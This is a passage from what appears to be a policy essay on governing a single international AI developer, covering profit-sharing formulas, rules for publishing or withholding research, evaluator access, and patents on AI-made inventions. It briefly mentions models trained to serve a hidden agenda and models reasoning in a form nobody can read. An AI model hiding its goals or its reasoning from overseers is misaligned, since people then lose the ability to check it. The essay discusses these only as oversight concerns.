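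One weakness of the plan is that the United States could set prices and dividends alone. Forethought does not list either among the decisions that need two-thirds of the votes, and all other decisions need only a simple majority, which the United States has with its 52%. It could reinvest all of the profit for years, or sell the service at cost and pass the gain to users, many of them American. A country that had stopped its frontier programme in return for a share of the profit would then receive nothing, even though nobody had broken the treaty.

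Intelsat's founders protected themselves against this in the 1964 agreement, which let the United States set the rate of charge only if other members with at least 12.5% of the votes agreed. Forethought could add prices and dividends to its list of major decisions. A minimum payment based on revenue would protect the smaller countries even better, because they would not need any votes to receive it.

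### Paying states for what they add

Forethought gives the United States just over half because it expects the Americans to refuse anything less. The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953, offers a more systematic way to turn what each state brings to a project into a share. It pays each participant its average marginal contribution. A marginal contribution is the amount by which a group's total rises when the participant joins, and the average covers every possible order of joining:

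φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

In this formula, φᵢ is the share of participant i, n is the number of participants, and v is the value that a group can produce. P is the group of participants that joined before i. The sum covers all n! orders of joining, or six for three participants.

Suppose two states, U and C, have frontier programmes. A third, S, has no programme but makes machines that chip factories need. Alone, U could produce $50 billion, C $30 billion and S nothing. U and C together could produce $90 billion, U and S $80 billion, and C and S $50 billion. All three could produce $120 billion.

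| Order of joining | U adds | C adds | S adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, C, S | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| U, S, C | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| C, U, S | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| C, S, U | 70 | 30 | 20 |
| S, U, C | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| S, C, U | 70 | 50 | 0 |
| Average | 63.3 | 38.3 | 18.3 |

In the third row, for example, C starts with 30. U adds 60, which brings the total to 90, and S adds 30, which brings it to 120. S receives $18.3 billion although it could earn nothing alone, because both of the others earn more with its machines.

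No pair could do better by leaving. For example, U and C together receive $101.7 billion but could make only $90 billion without S. This stability is an advantage for a treaty that has to keep powerful members, but the Shapley value does not always produce it.

A poor country, P, that has no programme, no chipmaking machines and nothing else the others need would add nothing to any group. The Shapley value depends only on contributions, so P would receive nothing, however large its population or great its need. The members could still give P a share for other reasons, such as fairness or the wish for a stable world.

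Country P might still contribute something by obeying the ban. If a company could move its laboratory to P and endanger everyone, P's signature would be valuable, and P would receive a share of the revenues. But this rewards a country for being a potential nuisance, and a government could raise its payment by inviting such a company in.

More seriously, a race makes the standalone values unreliable. The calculation assumes that U can make $50 billion alone, whatever the others do. But if U stays out, C will probably continue too, perhaps with S as its partner. U might then win the market, lose it or cause an accident by rushing. U's standalone value therefore depends on how the other states group themselves and can't be given as a single number.

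Errors in these numbers change everyone's share. Suppose the danger of a race reduces what U can expect alone from $50 billion to $20 billion, and C from $30 billion to $10 billion, while the other values stay the same. The shares become $56.7 billion for U, $36.7 billion for C and $26.7 billion for S. S gains more than $8 billion although it contributes the same machines.

Governments would therefore have a financial reason to misrepresent the risk. U could claim a larger share by insisting that it would win a race safely, and could back this up by spending more on its programme during the negotiations. S would have a reason to describe the race as extremely dangerous. Negotiators can use the Shapley value to find which assumptions they disagree about, but they shouldn't expect it to settle the division.

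### The Windfall Clause and the seabed

Negotiators could also let the payment rise with the developer's success, so they wouldn't have to predict that success in advance. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a version of this for private companies, called the Windfall Clause, in which an AI company promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Companies might agree because the promise costs them almost nothing unless they make such profits.

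One illustrative version measures the company's profit as a share of world output. The company gives nothing from profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above 10%. If the world economy produces $120 trillion a year, the first two thresholds are $120 billion and $1.2 trillion.

| Annual profit | Windfall Clause | Forethought's 10% |
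|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $10 billion |
| $1,000 billion | $8.8 billion | $100 billion |
| $5,000 billion | $771 billion | $500 billion |

The Windfall Clause is therefore less generous until annual profit reaches about $2,300 billion. Countries that want money soon would prefer Forethought's share, while those that mainly fear being left behind by an enormously rich developer would do better with the Windfall Clause. A treaty could combine the two by setting the share at 10% from the start and raising it at higher profits. However, the Windfall Clause doesn't settle who should receive the money, and it has the same problem that profit is hard to define.

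The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea bases payments for some seabed minerals on production rather than profit. A country that extracts minerals from its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from the coast pays nothing for the first five years of production at a site. In the sixth year, it pays 1% of the value or volume of production. The rate rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 7% in the twelfth year, and then stays there. A country whose site produced $1 billion of minerals a year would eventually pay $70 million a year, even if the mining company made a loss.

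A 7% share of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have been $1.19 billion. But the five payment-free years, which give a mine time to recover its costs, would make little sense for AI. If the developer counted each model as a new site, it would replace most models before any payment on them was due. A treaty would have to count the five years only once, for the whole organisation.

The payments go through the International Seabed Authority, which must distribute them equitably and consider the needs of developing countries, especially the poorest and the landlocked. For minerals from the international seabed, which belongs to no country, the convention again requires equitable sharing but left the members to work out a formula later. This made the convention easier to agree on, but a state about to close its AI laboratories has good reason to insist on a formula before it signs.

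### Selling shares instead of giving them away

All of these rules assume that somebody first collects the money and then gives part of it to governments. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) instead suggests letting people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. The host country would set safety rules and promise not to seize the companies. Bostrom describes one version with a monopoly and another with several companies, which is closer to the present situation, and does not choose between them.

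In Bostrom's example of a single American company, all shares earn the same profit but have different voting rights. Class A shares carry one vote, Class B shares 10 and Class C shares 1,000. Anybody in the world could buy Class A shares, while the company could reserve the other two classes for citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI. Some Class C shares could go to founders. He also suggests a high limit on what any one country can own, such as 20%. Foreigners could then receive a large part of the profit without much control over the company.

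Bostrom compares a nationalised American project with the world's existing share ownership using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, if everybody owns the same amount, to almost 1, if one person owns everything. Americans make up about 4.2% of the world's population. If they owned the whole project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates the coefficient for existing share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly lower but still very unequal. Taxes on profits and dividends would spread the money further. With several companies, competition would also turn part of the profit into lower prices.

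However, the comparison is of who owns the project, which differs from who gains from it. Someone who buys $1,000 of shares gives up $1,000 in cash, whereas Forethought's 10% is a gift. The share price already includes the profits that investors expect, so the buyer does better than with other investments only if the company exceeds those expectations. Most of the windfall so far has gone to founders and early investors. People who cannot afford shares gain nothing directly, although Bostrom points out that governments and charities could buy some on their behalf.

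Shares are better suited to governments that have money and fear losing the race. If a country of 1.4 billion people owned 20% of an American company that made $1 trillion a year, it would receive $200 billion a year before tax. Under Forethought's plan, it would receive $8.8 billion for being in good standing. The country would have to buy the shares first, probably at an enormous price, but it would be rich if its rival won. Bostrom doesn't think this is enough to make America's rivals abandon their own programmes today, though it might make them hurry a little less. The American government would also have to allow the purchase, and it currently reviews foreign investments in sensitive companies and can block them on security grounds.

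## Publishing research or keeping it secret

A sole developer could give its research to every country, because knowledge, unlike money, does not have to be divided. Whether it should share a particular result depends on what people could do with it, which differs greatly between a new antibiotic and a faster way to train a model.

### Five kinds of knowledge

| Kind of knowledge | Who gains if the laboratory publishes it | What publication could enable |
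|---|---|---|
| Scientific results, such as a drug design or a proof | Researchers, companies and patients everywhere | Usually nothing bad, but some results help people build weapons or break into computers |
| Safety methods, such as a way to detect that a model is lying | Anyone who runs a model, and anyone whom a badly behaved model could harm | More capable models, and ways around the checks |
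| Test results and incident reports | Governments, outside scientists and users | Thieves learn which models are worth stealing, and attackers learn where the safeguards fail |
| Training methods | Anyone with chips, including universities | Secret projects that need fewer chips |
| Model weights | Anyone with a computer large enough to run the model | Immediate misuse, without safeguards |

Model weights cause the least disagreement, because even advocates of very open research want to protect them. They are also the easiest to guard, because the files are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, while the idea behind a training method may fit on one page, and a researcher who resigns may remember it.

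Safety methods can be hard to separate from training methods, so deciding whether to publish them is harder than it may seem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began largely as safety research. It then helped turn language models into products like ChatGPT.

Test results can also reveal more than they seem to. If a laboratory publishes how its models' scores rose with the compute it used, a competitor can work out how efficient the laboratory's training methods are. The competitor doesn't learn what the methods are, but it learns that they exist and roughly how much they help.

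### MAGIC's case for secrecy

Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to vet its research before sharing it, even with member states, because a method that makes small models stronger might also make large ones dangerous. If MAGIC's researchers found a way to get the abilities of GPT-4 from a model a tenth of its size, the small model would be easier to understand and control. But anyone who read about the method could apply it to their largest model, and might get something far more capable than GPT-4.

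MAGIC's staff would sign non-disclosure agreements, and non-compete clauses to stop them from working on similar projects after they left. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that secrecy can work, because the American military kept its nature secret from 1942 to 1946 although 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. The project did keep its secret from the newspapers, but it failed to keep it from the Soviet Union, the country that mattered most. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviets, who tested a close copy in 1949.

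Hausenloy and colleagues admit that secrecy also has a drawback for safety, since more research groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress on it than one closed laboratory. They suggest that MAGIC could instead be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, but this would make security harder.

### Banning the research itself

Secrecy doesn't help if somebody else makes the same discovery. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, would therefore restrict the research as well as its publication. The agreement it proposes in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require no approval or monitoring below 10²².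 If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given ability about threefold a year, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without telling the inspectors.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. A comparable discovery could undermine the treaty before anyone had time to lower its limits.

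A version of the treaty text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, lists the research that a new agency would restrict:

- better methods for creating frontier models
- training spread over many places or done on consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- better designs for those chips

The agency would classify each activity on the list as controlled or banned. Researchers could continue controlled work if their government monitored it and let the agency review it. Nobody could do, fund, teach or publish banned work. Research on prompting would remain unrestricted, since a better prompt does not change a model's weights.

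Suppose a graduate student working on weather forecasts accidentally finds a way to train any neural network twice as fast. Under the draft, her government would have to provide a secure way to report and contain such discoveries, and would pass the report to the agency. She might never be able to publish the best idea of her career, and her colleagues would miss out on better forecasts if the agency took a strict view.

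To verify compliance with the ban, the agency could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They also call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and hope to keep these narrow.

A laboratory under these rules would have few training methods to publish or hide. But Scher and colleagues allow for a joint developer later, listing a globally monitored project that proceeds with due caution as one possible condition for lifting the limits.

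### Plan A and total research transparency

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, wants almost the reverse. In its *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. Dozens of companies around the world then catch up with the leaders. The group calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

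"All AI research" has exceptions. The group's *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* divides computing between two types of data centre. One type only runs approved models for customers. The other trains new models and runs experiments, and stores its information in two databases. Nobody, including the researchers, can view the database that holds the weights and some of the training data. The second database holds nearly everything else, such as code, prompts and the written reasoning of AI systems, and anybody can request material from it. Outsiders could also buy computing time in these data centres and run experiments on half-trained models, as the companies' own researchers do.

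To protect the weights, the plan limits the data leaving these centres to about one megabyte a second. That is roughly 300 pages of plain text every second, which is plenty for publishing algorithms. A thief with sole use of the connection could extract a terabyte of weights in only about twelve days. But other users would be competing for the connection, and everything that left would go into a free public archive, where auditors could look for hidden weights.

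The AI Futures Project favors publishing research mainly because secrecy leads to bad decisions. A government that regulates a secretive industry gets its technical advice from the industry's employees, who have a conflict of interest. If the evidence is public, academics and rival companies can find mistakes in a company's argument that its model is safe. Many more people could also work on safety, and the public could check whether a developer had trained a model to serve a hidden agenda.

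Publishing research should also weaken the incentive to race. Many current models write out their reasoning, so people can read it and notice when something is wrong. A company might gain an advantage with a model that reasons in a form nobody can read, and each company has to worry that another will try it first. If every company could see and copy the others' research, the advantage would disappear quickly, and companies would have less reason to take the risk.

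On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, one reader of *AI 2040 Plan A* objected that the plan neglects the advantage of being first. A company that sells a better model for six months before others copy it can still make a lot of money. Another objection was that publication is irreversible, whereas a government can publish a secret method later if secrecy turns out to be a mistake.

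The group admits that a company might avoid safety research that could embarrass it, because it could not hide the results. The group also expects the leading AI companies and much of the American government to oppose the plan, because their competitors would catch up.

Only some of the reasons for Plan A apply to a sole developer. Such a developer would have no lawful competitors to race against, and helping other laboratories catch up would defeat the purpose of the monopoly. But the arguments about bad advice and hidden agendas become more important, because a monopoly's customers cannot switch to a competitor.

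### What a leaked method is worth

The AI Futures Project says the choice depends on whether secret projects or poor regulation are the greater danger, and considers poor regulation worse. Its view assumes that controls on chips will still work after everyone knows the best training methods. If inspectors can find nearly every large collection of chips, a secret project cannot do much even with excellent methods. MIRI rejects this assumption because better methods reduce the number of chips a secret project needs, until inspectors can no longer find them.

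The group has published very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would reach outsiders under different rules. Under total transparency, about 67% would. Much of the rest consists of improvements to large data sets. The figure would be 47% if researchers and auditors worked inside a secure area but went home regularly, and 14% if nobody could leave or send any information out.

Suppose that methods improve threefold a year for five years, through many small steps of equal size, and that a secret project learns a given share of those steps. If it learned all of them, its methods would improve 243-fold.

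| Rule | Share leaked | Reduction in compute a secret project needs after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Total transparency | 67% | About 40-fold |
| Staff can go home | 47% | About 13-fold |
| Staff cannot leave | 14% | About twofold |

Ordinary secrecy reduces the project's gain by a factor of three, which is only one year of progress. MAGIC, with its background checks and non-disclosure agreements, would probably be closer to ordinary secrecy than to the strictest arrangement. Keeping researchers inside a data centre for years would achieve much more, but few good scientists would agree to it. The group says its members are not security experts and that it would welcome better estimates.

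Plan A is closer in practice to MIRI's treaty than it first appears, because the AI Futures Project also wants governments to limit algorithmic progress. Its main protection against leaks is to prevent new secrets from being developed. But an Alignment Forum reader pointed out that new techniques might make existing open-weight models dangerously capable. Improving such a model might take far fewer chips than training a new one.

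Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) argues that openness about safety measures and a developer's goals is plausibly good in both the short and the long term. Openness about source code and science, and possibly about capabilities, could make competition closer around the time advanced AI arrives. A developer with a small lead cannot adopt a safety method that causes delay without risking that lead.

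Bostrom and the AI Futures Project seem to disagree about whether publication makes a race worse, but they assume different rules. Under Plan A, governments limit how fast every developer can move, so the leader can lose its lead without having to rush. Bostrom's concern applies when no such limit exists. It also applies when a sole developer faces secret projects, because every method the developer publishes shortens how long it can safely pause.

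### CERN and the atomic bomb

Article II of CERN's 1953 convention rules out work for military requirements and says that the organisation's results must be "published or otherwise made generally available". This duty is easy to accept because particle physics rarely has immediate practical uses, and knowing about the Higgs boson does not make it easy for a country to build an accelerator like CERN's. Publication can also be delayed. The large experiments plan to start releasing their data for outside research about five years after collecting it, so that the teams who built the detectors can use it first.

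The United States took the opposite approach to nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about how to design and produce them secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen thinks of it at home. People call such information "born secret", and it stays secret until the government decides otherwise. Congress wanted a civilian nuclear industry, so in 1954 it relaxed the law to let the government share some of the information with companies.

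The courts have never fully tested whether this doctrine violates the right to free speech. In 1979 the government got an order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The writer had relied largely on public sources. After a newspaper published similar information, the government dropped the case before it reached the Supreme Court.

The two rules differ most when nobody has time to review each result. Under CERN's rule, a result becomes public unless somebody finds a reason to stop it, while under the American rule it stays secret unless somebody approves it. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in one day. If a sole developer produced that many, a committee reviewing five a week would need almost three years to get through them. In the meantime, the default rule would determine whether most of the results were public.

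A sole developer could follow CERN's rule and publish its scientific results, except on subjects such as pathogens and software attacks, and follow the American rule and keep its training methods and weights secret. Safety methods and test results fit neither rule well, because the public needs them most but publishing them can reveal how the laboratory trains its models.

### The evidence on Anthropic's research

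METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, investigated in autumn 2026 how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the speed-up.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, because publishing it could accelerate other AI developers. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so other scientists couldn't check whether METR had interpreted it correctly.

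METR does not always face this problem. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. This may depend on the subject, since a report on the speed of research has to discuss training methods and compute, which companies guard most closely.

In November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the information was commercially sensitive. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a reason not to publish something is no reason to withhold it from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by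 11 December.

CERN's rule would have made all the evidence public, and under Plan A outsiders could have looked up much of it. Under the born-secret rule, even the finding that progress had doubled might have stayed hidden. That would have been the worst outcome, because governments need to know how fast AI is improving, and nobody could learn how to improve a model from that number alone.

A sole developer would have no lawful competitors, so it could not use Anthropic's commercial argument for redactions, but it could make the same redactions to avoid helping secret projects. Member states that had closed their own laboratories would then, like Byrne, know that something important was happening but have to trust somebody else's account of why. Confidential access for a few delegates from each state would be a reasonable minimum, although with a hundred members even this would mean several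 hundred people.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK was a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or software update comes from its supposed sender. Its designers wanted it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

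Halving the strength of a key is a serious loss, because cryptographers measure strength in bits and each lost bit halves the attacker's work. If a scheme dropped from 128 bits to 64, an attack would become about 18 billion billion times easier.

Publishing the attack on HAWK was clearly right. Nobody had deployed the scheme, so criminals gained nothing, and governments avoided adopting a weak standard. The attack also revealed little about how Anthropic had trained the model. A rule that automatically made every code-breaking finding secret could have left the experts reviewing a broken scheme.

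The decision would have been much harder if banks and governments had already been using HAWK. Security researchers usually tell the maker of a faulty program first and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days. But replacing a signature scheme in millions of devices can take years. The developer would have to warn users without telling everyone how the attack works, and the warning would encourage others to look for it. Anyone with a similar model could soon find it for $100,000.

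If a sole developer's model found a flaw in a digital signature scheme, outsiders might not have a similar model that could find it, so the flaw could stay secret for longer. This would give users more time to replace the scheme, but it would also tempt members' intelligence agencies to exploit the flaw against rivals, which they could do for years if the organisation said nothing. The treaty would therefore need to forbid members from using unpublished flaws and set a date by which the organisation had to warn everyone affected.

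### Who decides, and for how long

The laboratory's director knows the research best and can decide quickly whether to publish it, but may want to hide mistakes. A council of member states has more legitimacy, but its members might vote to suppress results that their own agencies wanted to exploit. An independent panel would have neither motive, but its members would need access to the most sensitive research and might depend on the laboratory to explain it.

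MIRI's draft treaty has a useful rule for urgent cases. The head of the agency can change the boundary of restricted research immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless a 15-member council approves it. The council first seeks consensus, and after 24 hours a majority can decide. A sole developer could use the same procedure to withhold a result. It would be less suitable for urgent publication, because a published result can't be made secret again when the 30 days run out.

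Incident reports need a stricter rule, because the laboratory has the strongest motive to hide them. The treaty could require publication within, say, 30 days. It could let the panel remove technical details, but never the fact that the incident happened.

How long to keep research secret depends on what ends the danger of publishing it. The danger from a software flaw ends when the flaw is repaired. The danger from a training method may end when others discover it independently, since further secrecy then only keeps honest researchers ignorant. Time alone does not make a training method safe to publish, and cheaper chips may make it more dangerous. Scher and colleagues therefore set no end date for their research limits, which might last for decades. They suggest waiting until researchers have been solving safety problems for years and experts agree on how to control superintelligence.

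An open-ended rule makes it easy to keep things secret out of habit. The panel could prevent this by reviewing each secret every two years and publishing any whose secrecy was no longer well justified. It could also list the number and kinds of documents the laboratory was withholding, as long as their titles did not reveal too much.

### Checking a laboratory that publishes little

Outsiders can learn something about a model by using it. The AI Futures Project considers direct access perhaps the most important form of transparency, because test scores and descriptions are much less informative. But users see only the version the laboratory offers, and cannot tell how it was trained or whether a stronger one exists.

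Evaluators who work inside the laboratory can see more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. METR also has the right to tell readers that Anthropic has removed something, and whether a conclusion depended on it.

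Such evaluators can publicly disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outside evaluators have a harder time. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a METR employee, describes the work on the four-company report. The evaluators had to justify in advance why each question mattered for safety, so they could not simply ask a company to describe its training process. A friend compared this to a security inspection in which the inspector never sees the building's plans and has to ask whether anyone knows of an unlocked door. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss all the answers. When others saw the material, they raised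 many points that the small group had missed.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, not only a verdict. Otherwise, nobody can tell a good evaluator from one that is too friendly with the company. Cotra adds that competitors mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. A sole developer would have no competitors to inform, but countries that used its models or built smaller ones would still need the details of its safety work.

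Staff can also report what evaluators miss. MIRI's draft would void any non-disclosure agreement that stopped people from reporting violations to the agency, and would require governments to offer whistleblowers asylum. MAGIC's threat of prison for leaks would need a similar exception, or employees would be afraid to report the incidents that outsiders most need to hear about.

An international organisation could also let rival members send their own evaluators. If American and Chinese teams examined the same evidence and reached the same conclusion, other states would have good reason to believe it. But the AI Futures Project expects that people who regularly enter and leave such a facility would pass most of its algorithms to their governments. The laboratory would therefore have to accept that the states best able to check it would also learn how to build its models.

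## Ownership and licensing of inventions and applications

Even if a drug's design is published, a company may need the patent owner's permission to make the drug. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally for 20 years from the date of the application. The treaty would therefore have to specify who owns inventions produced by the sole developer's models and on what terms others may use them.

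### Five possible owners

| Owner | Argument for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation | It can license everybody on the same terms | Whoever controls its votes controls the licences |
| Its members jointly | They paid for the work | Co-owners can block or undercut each other |
| The contractor that runs the model | Companies work harder for something they can keep | Governments pay and a private firm collects |
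| The user who gave the prompt | The user chose the problem and may know best what to do with the answer | Two users can get the same answer |
| Nobody | Anyone can use the invention free of charge | Perhaps nobody will pay to turn it into a product |

Intelsat's founders chose to own their satellites jointly, with each member holding an undivided share in proportion to its contribution. This works for satellites, which one manager can run for everybody, but it would be awkward for patents. In the United States, a co-owner can usually license a patent without asking or paying the others, while in Britain it needs their consent. Any member could therefore sell cheap American licences against the others' wishes and veto any British licence.

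User ownership is hard to apply when several people ask a model the same question. Scientific American describes two papers that appeared on the same day, one by Ragavan and the other by Ananth and Sahai. Ragavan and Sahai had heard the same open question at a research institute in Berkeley that month and had worked on it separately with the same OpenAI model. Both papers credited the model with the core ideas. If the result had been a patentable invention, most patent offices would have favoured whoever filed first, perhaps by only a few hours.

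### Patents without a human inventor

In the United States, only a human can be an inventor. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), the patent office's current instructions to examiners, treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. A person must have conceived the invention, which means having a specific solution in mind, not just "a general goal or research plan". Someone who asks a model for a cure for pancreatic cancer and receives a molecule has probably not invented that molecule.

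The American computer scientist Stephen Thaler has tested the rule in many countries by applying for patents on inventions that he attributes to his AI system, DABUS.

| Jurisdiction | Position |
|---|---|
| European Patent Office | The inventor must be a person with legal capacity (2021) |
| United Kingdom | An AI cannot be an inventor, and owning the AI gives no right to a patent (2023) |
| Germany | The inventor must be human, but Thaler could name himself as the person who had prompted the AI (2024) |
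| Japan | Only humans can be inventors (2025) |
| China | The patent office accepts only humans as inventors |
| South Africa | The patent office granted a patent naming DABUS, without examining the invention's merits (2021) |

The same drug could therefore get a patent in Germany but not in the United States. Filing first in South Africa would not help, because the US patent office rejects priority claims based on a foreign application that names an AI as the only inventor.

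American examiners won't catch every problem. They normally presume that the people named on an application are the real inventors. The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) explain that the new guidance rests on the same court decisions as the stricter version of 2024, but encourages examiners to grant more patents. It does not bind the courts, so a competitor can still challenge a patent later. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026) reports a warning by the law firm Nixon Peabody that a single claim without a human inventor might invalidate a whole patent. (A patent's claims are the numbered statements of what it covers.)

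The firm's advice depends on how the user wrote the prompt. A scientist who gives the model genetic data from particular cancer patients and asks for genes that meet stated conditions has a good case for being named an inventor. A scientist who asks it to find every possible therapy in the data would have to show creative selection or testing afterwards.

The more a model does by itself, the less there is for anyone to own. Most of OpenAI's October mathematics results came from a single prompt per problem, and a drug found that way might well have no valid American patent. Nixon Peabody suggests keeping such inventions secret or having people develop them further. Secrecy would defeat the purpose of a treaty that promised to share inventions, and the extra human work might be little more than a legal formality. Atamewan (2026) argues in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build* that buyers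 should price in doubt about who invented something as a separate risk. A company would therefore pay the sole developer less for a licence that a court might later make worthless.

Software raises the same problem under copyright, since American courts require a human author. The developer could still charge for an application by running it on its own computers, but once it handed out the code, a contract might be its only way to stop copying.

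### Credit for AI mathematics

Mathematicians cannot patent a theorem, but they care who gets the credit. In May 2026 OpenAI published a paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry, with "OpenAI" as its only author. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck objected to singling out the people who had prompted the model and checked the proof, because the whole company had contributed. Anthropic has gone further and listed its model Claude as an author, according to Quanta Magazine.

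The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), and more than 4,400 people have signed it. The declaration reserves credit and responsibility for humans. It also notes that models learn from published mathematics and often don't cite the work they draw on. Crediting the model, or the company that owns it, can hide the people whose ideas the model used.

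Most publishers already refuse to list AI tools as authors, on the grounds that a tool cannot take responsibility for a paper. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Pennock, 2026) makes the same argument about systems that do research independently. The argument is weaker against listing companies, which can correct or withdraw a paper, as OpenAI did with three of its manuscripts. But the Association for Computing Machinery, a large scientific society, requires every author to be an identifiable human being (Silicon Reckoner, *Quick clarification on authorship*), which also excludes companies.

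*What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) recounts that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The problem carries a $1 million prize, and if the model did most of the work, it isn't obvious whether the prize should go to Alpöge, his employer or nobody.

Some mathematicians want their field to care less about credit, rather than work out who should get it. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want the profession to give up its "ownership culture" of priority and publication records. András Juhász of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that enlarging public knowledge is what matters, whether a human or an AI makes the discovery.

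A sole developer could list itself as the author of its papers and name the people who checked them. It would lose nothing by doing so, since credit for a theorem does not restrict its use. I worry more about scientists in member states, whose careers depend on publications that the organisation's model could produce in an afternoon.

### Intelsat's rules and Forethought's draft

Intelsat hired companies to develop its technology. According to the agreement's text in the UK Treaty Series, contractors had to disclose inventions that arose directly from the work, and members and their companies could use them without paying royalties, but only for the shared satellite system. A French company, for example, could not use an Intelsat invention in a television for free. The rule also excluded rockets, which had obvious military uses. If a contractor built in something it had invented earlier,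 members could use that on "fair and reasonable terms" where they needed it. These rights were narrower than the "free access to all inventions, technical data and information" that Forethought lists among the benefits of membership.

The permanent agreement kept this approach and added detail. INTELSAT was to acquire only the rights it needed, and contractors normally kept ownership. Members could use the inventions free of charge for the satellite system and negotiate a fair price with the owner for any other use. All members had to get the same terms.

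Such a division by purpose would be much harder to apply to AI. It is fairly clear whether an invention is for a satellite system, but a general model's inventions could be drugs, batteries or accounting software. If members could use these free of charge only "for the AI system", they would get very little.

Members also hoped to win contracts. Intelsat's rule was to buy the best equipment at the best price, and to spread contracts in proportion to members' investment only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time. This favoured countries that already had an aerospace industry. The *Statements of Committee IV of the Plenipotentiary Conference* (1969) record a debate on the rule. The British delegation replied to Venezuela and others that delegates should settle the right purchasing policy before considering whether certain countries needed "compensation". An AI developer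 with the same rule would buy most of its chips and data centres from a few members.

Forethought's draft treaty gives the new organisation ownership of everything it makes, including the models. Transferring the rights to a private company would need two-thirds of the votes, and under the proposal, two-thirds of the founders would also have to agree. The United States and the other eight founders would together hold 67% of the shares, just above the threshold, so they could transfer the technology to an American company even if every later member objected.

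The draft leaves open whether an ordinary licence counts as transferring the rights. If it doesn't, the United States could use its 52% to grant licences alone. An exclusive licence for the whole life of a patent is worth nearly as much to a company as the patent itself, so the treaty should require the higher majority for such licences as well as for transfers.

The rules should also cover what happens to the inventions if the organisation ends. After Intelsat was privatised, a small treaty body called ITSO remained to protect the members' "common heritage", their shared orbital positions and radio frequencies. SES, another satellite company, has since bought Intelsat (ITSO, 2025). In its *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii*, ITSO complains that members have lost several of these positions. In one case, the request to give up the position came four days before a stronger protection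 took effect.

### The terms of a licence

A licence is permission to use something that somebody else owns. These are the terms that matter most for a sole developer:

| Term | Meaning | Example for a drug |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive licence | Only one company may use the invention | One manufacturer sells the drug |
| Open licence | Anyone who accepts the conditions may use it | Any approved factory can make the drug |
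| Field of use | The licence covers certain purposes only | Cancer treatment but not veterinary use |
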